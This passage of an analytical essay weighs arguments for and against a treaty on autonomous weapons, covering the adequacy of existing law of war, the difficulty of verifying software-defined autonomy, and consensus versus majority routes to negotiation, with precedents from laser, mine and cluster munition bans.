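Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already forbids every attack that a treaty should forbid. If a robot shoots a civilian because its software cannot recognise civilians, using it near them was probably already unlawful. New rules might also prohibit weapons that could comply with the law better than soldiers do, which was Arkin's concern about a permanent ban.

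Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules set duties for people planning and carrying out attacks, but don't specify how much those people must know about what a machine will do. Two armies could accept the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers, yet one might allow a robot to search a town for ten minutes and the other for a month. A treaty could set common limits on time, area and targets. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent because states agreed to it in 1995 even though the general law of war already applied to lasers.

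The supporters have the better argument on this point. The Pentagon found that the general law did not give its own staff enough guidance, so it wrote a directive with separate rules on testing, review and human judgment. This does not prove that the rules must be binding, since shared voluntary standards could also fill in the details. But a binding treaty would be harder for a government to abandon in the middle of a war.

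### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can count tanks and missiles, but the difference between a semi-autonomous robot and an autonomous one may lie entirely in the software. A UGV with two modes looks the same in both, so an army could show inspectors the approval mode and switch to free mode the next day. Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their targeting software.

Attacks are also difficult to investigate. Ukrainian officials had the wreckage of two drones from the Zaporizhzhia attack in July 2026, but outsiders still could not establish whether a person had chosen the petrol station as the target. Treaty rules could require armies to keep tamper-resistant records of who selected each target. These records would help honest armies investigate their own attacks, but a government that had broken the rules would have a strong incentive to withhold them.

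Supporters can answer that some useful treaties have no inspections, such as the ban on blinding lasers, which armies have mostly respected. But an army can win without blinding lasers, and states may find autonomous weapons much harder to give up. Some limits would also be easier to check than others. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, an army's training data, test ranges and export brochures might show that it had built one, even if nobody could reconstruct a particular attack.

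### Consensus, or a treaty without the major powers

The CCW has 128 parties, any of which can block a new protocol. The Guardian reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That statement leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but the protocol did not ban or restrict any weapon.

States could avoid the obstacle by starting negotiations through a majority vote in the General Assembly, as the Stop Killer Robots campaign suggested before the conference. The 163 states that backed the October resolution outnumber the CCW's members, so at least 35 of them are not parties to the convention. A smaller group could also write a treaty outside the UN, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the October vote overstates support for a ban, because the resolution, as the ICRC describes it, calls for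 negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding.

The usual objection to such a treaty is that it would leave out the countries that build the weapons. Some diplomats said in 2021 that a ban would matter little if only states that do not make autonomous weapons joined it. Rules adopted by consensus, by contrast, would have the support of the United States, Russia and China, at least on paper.

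The experience with mines supports both sides. The 1997 treaty made mines harder to sell and led many countries to destroy their stocks, even though the United States and Russia never joined. In 2025, however, five members that border Russia decided to withdraw because they wanted mines for their defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure, especially if Russia stayed outside it.
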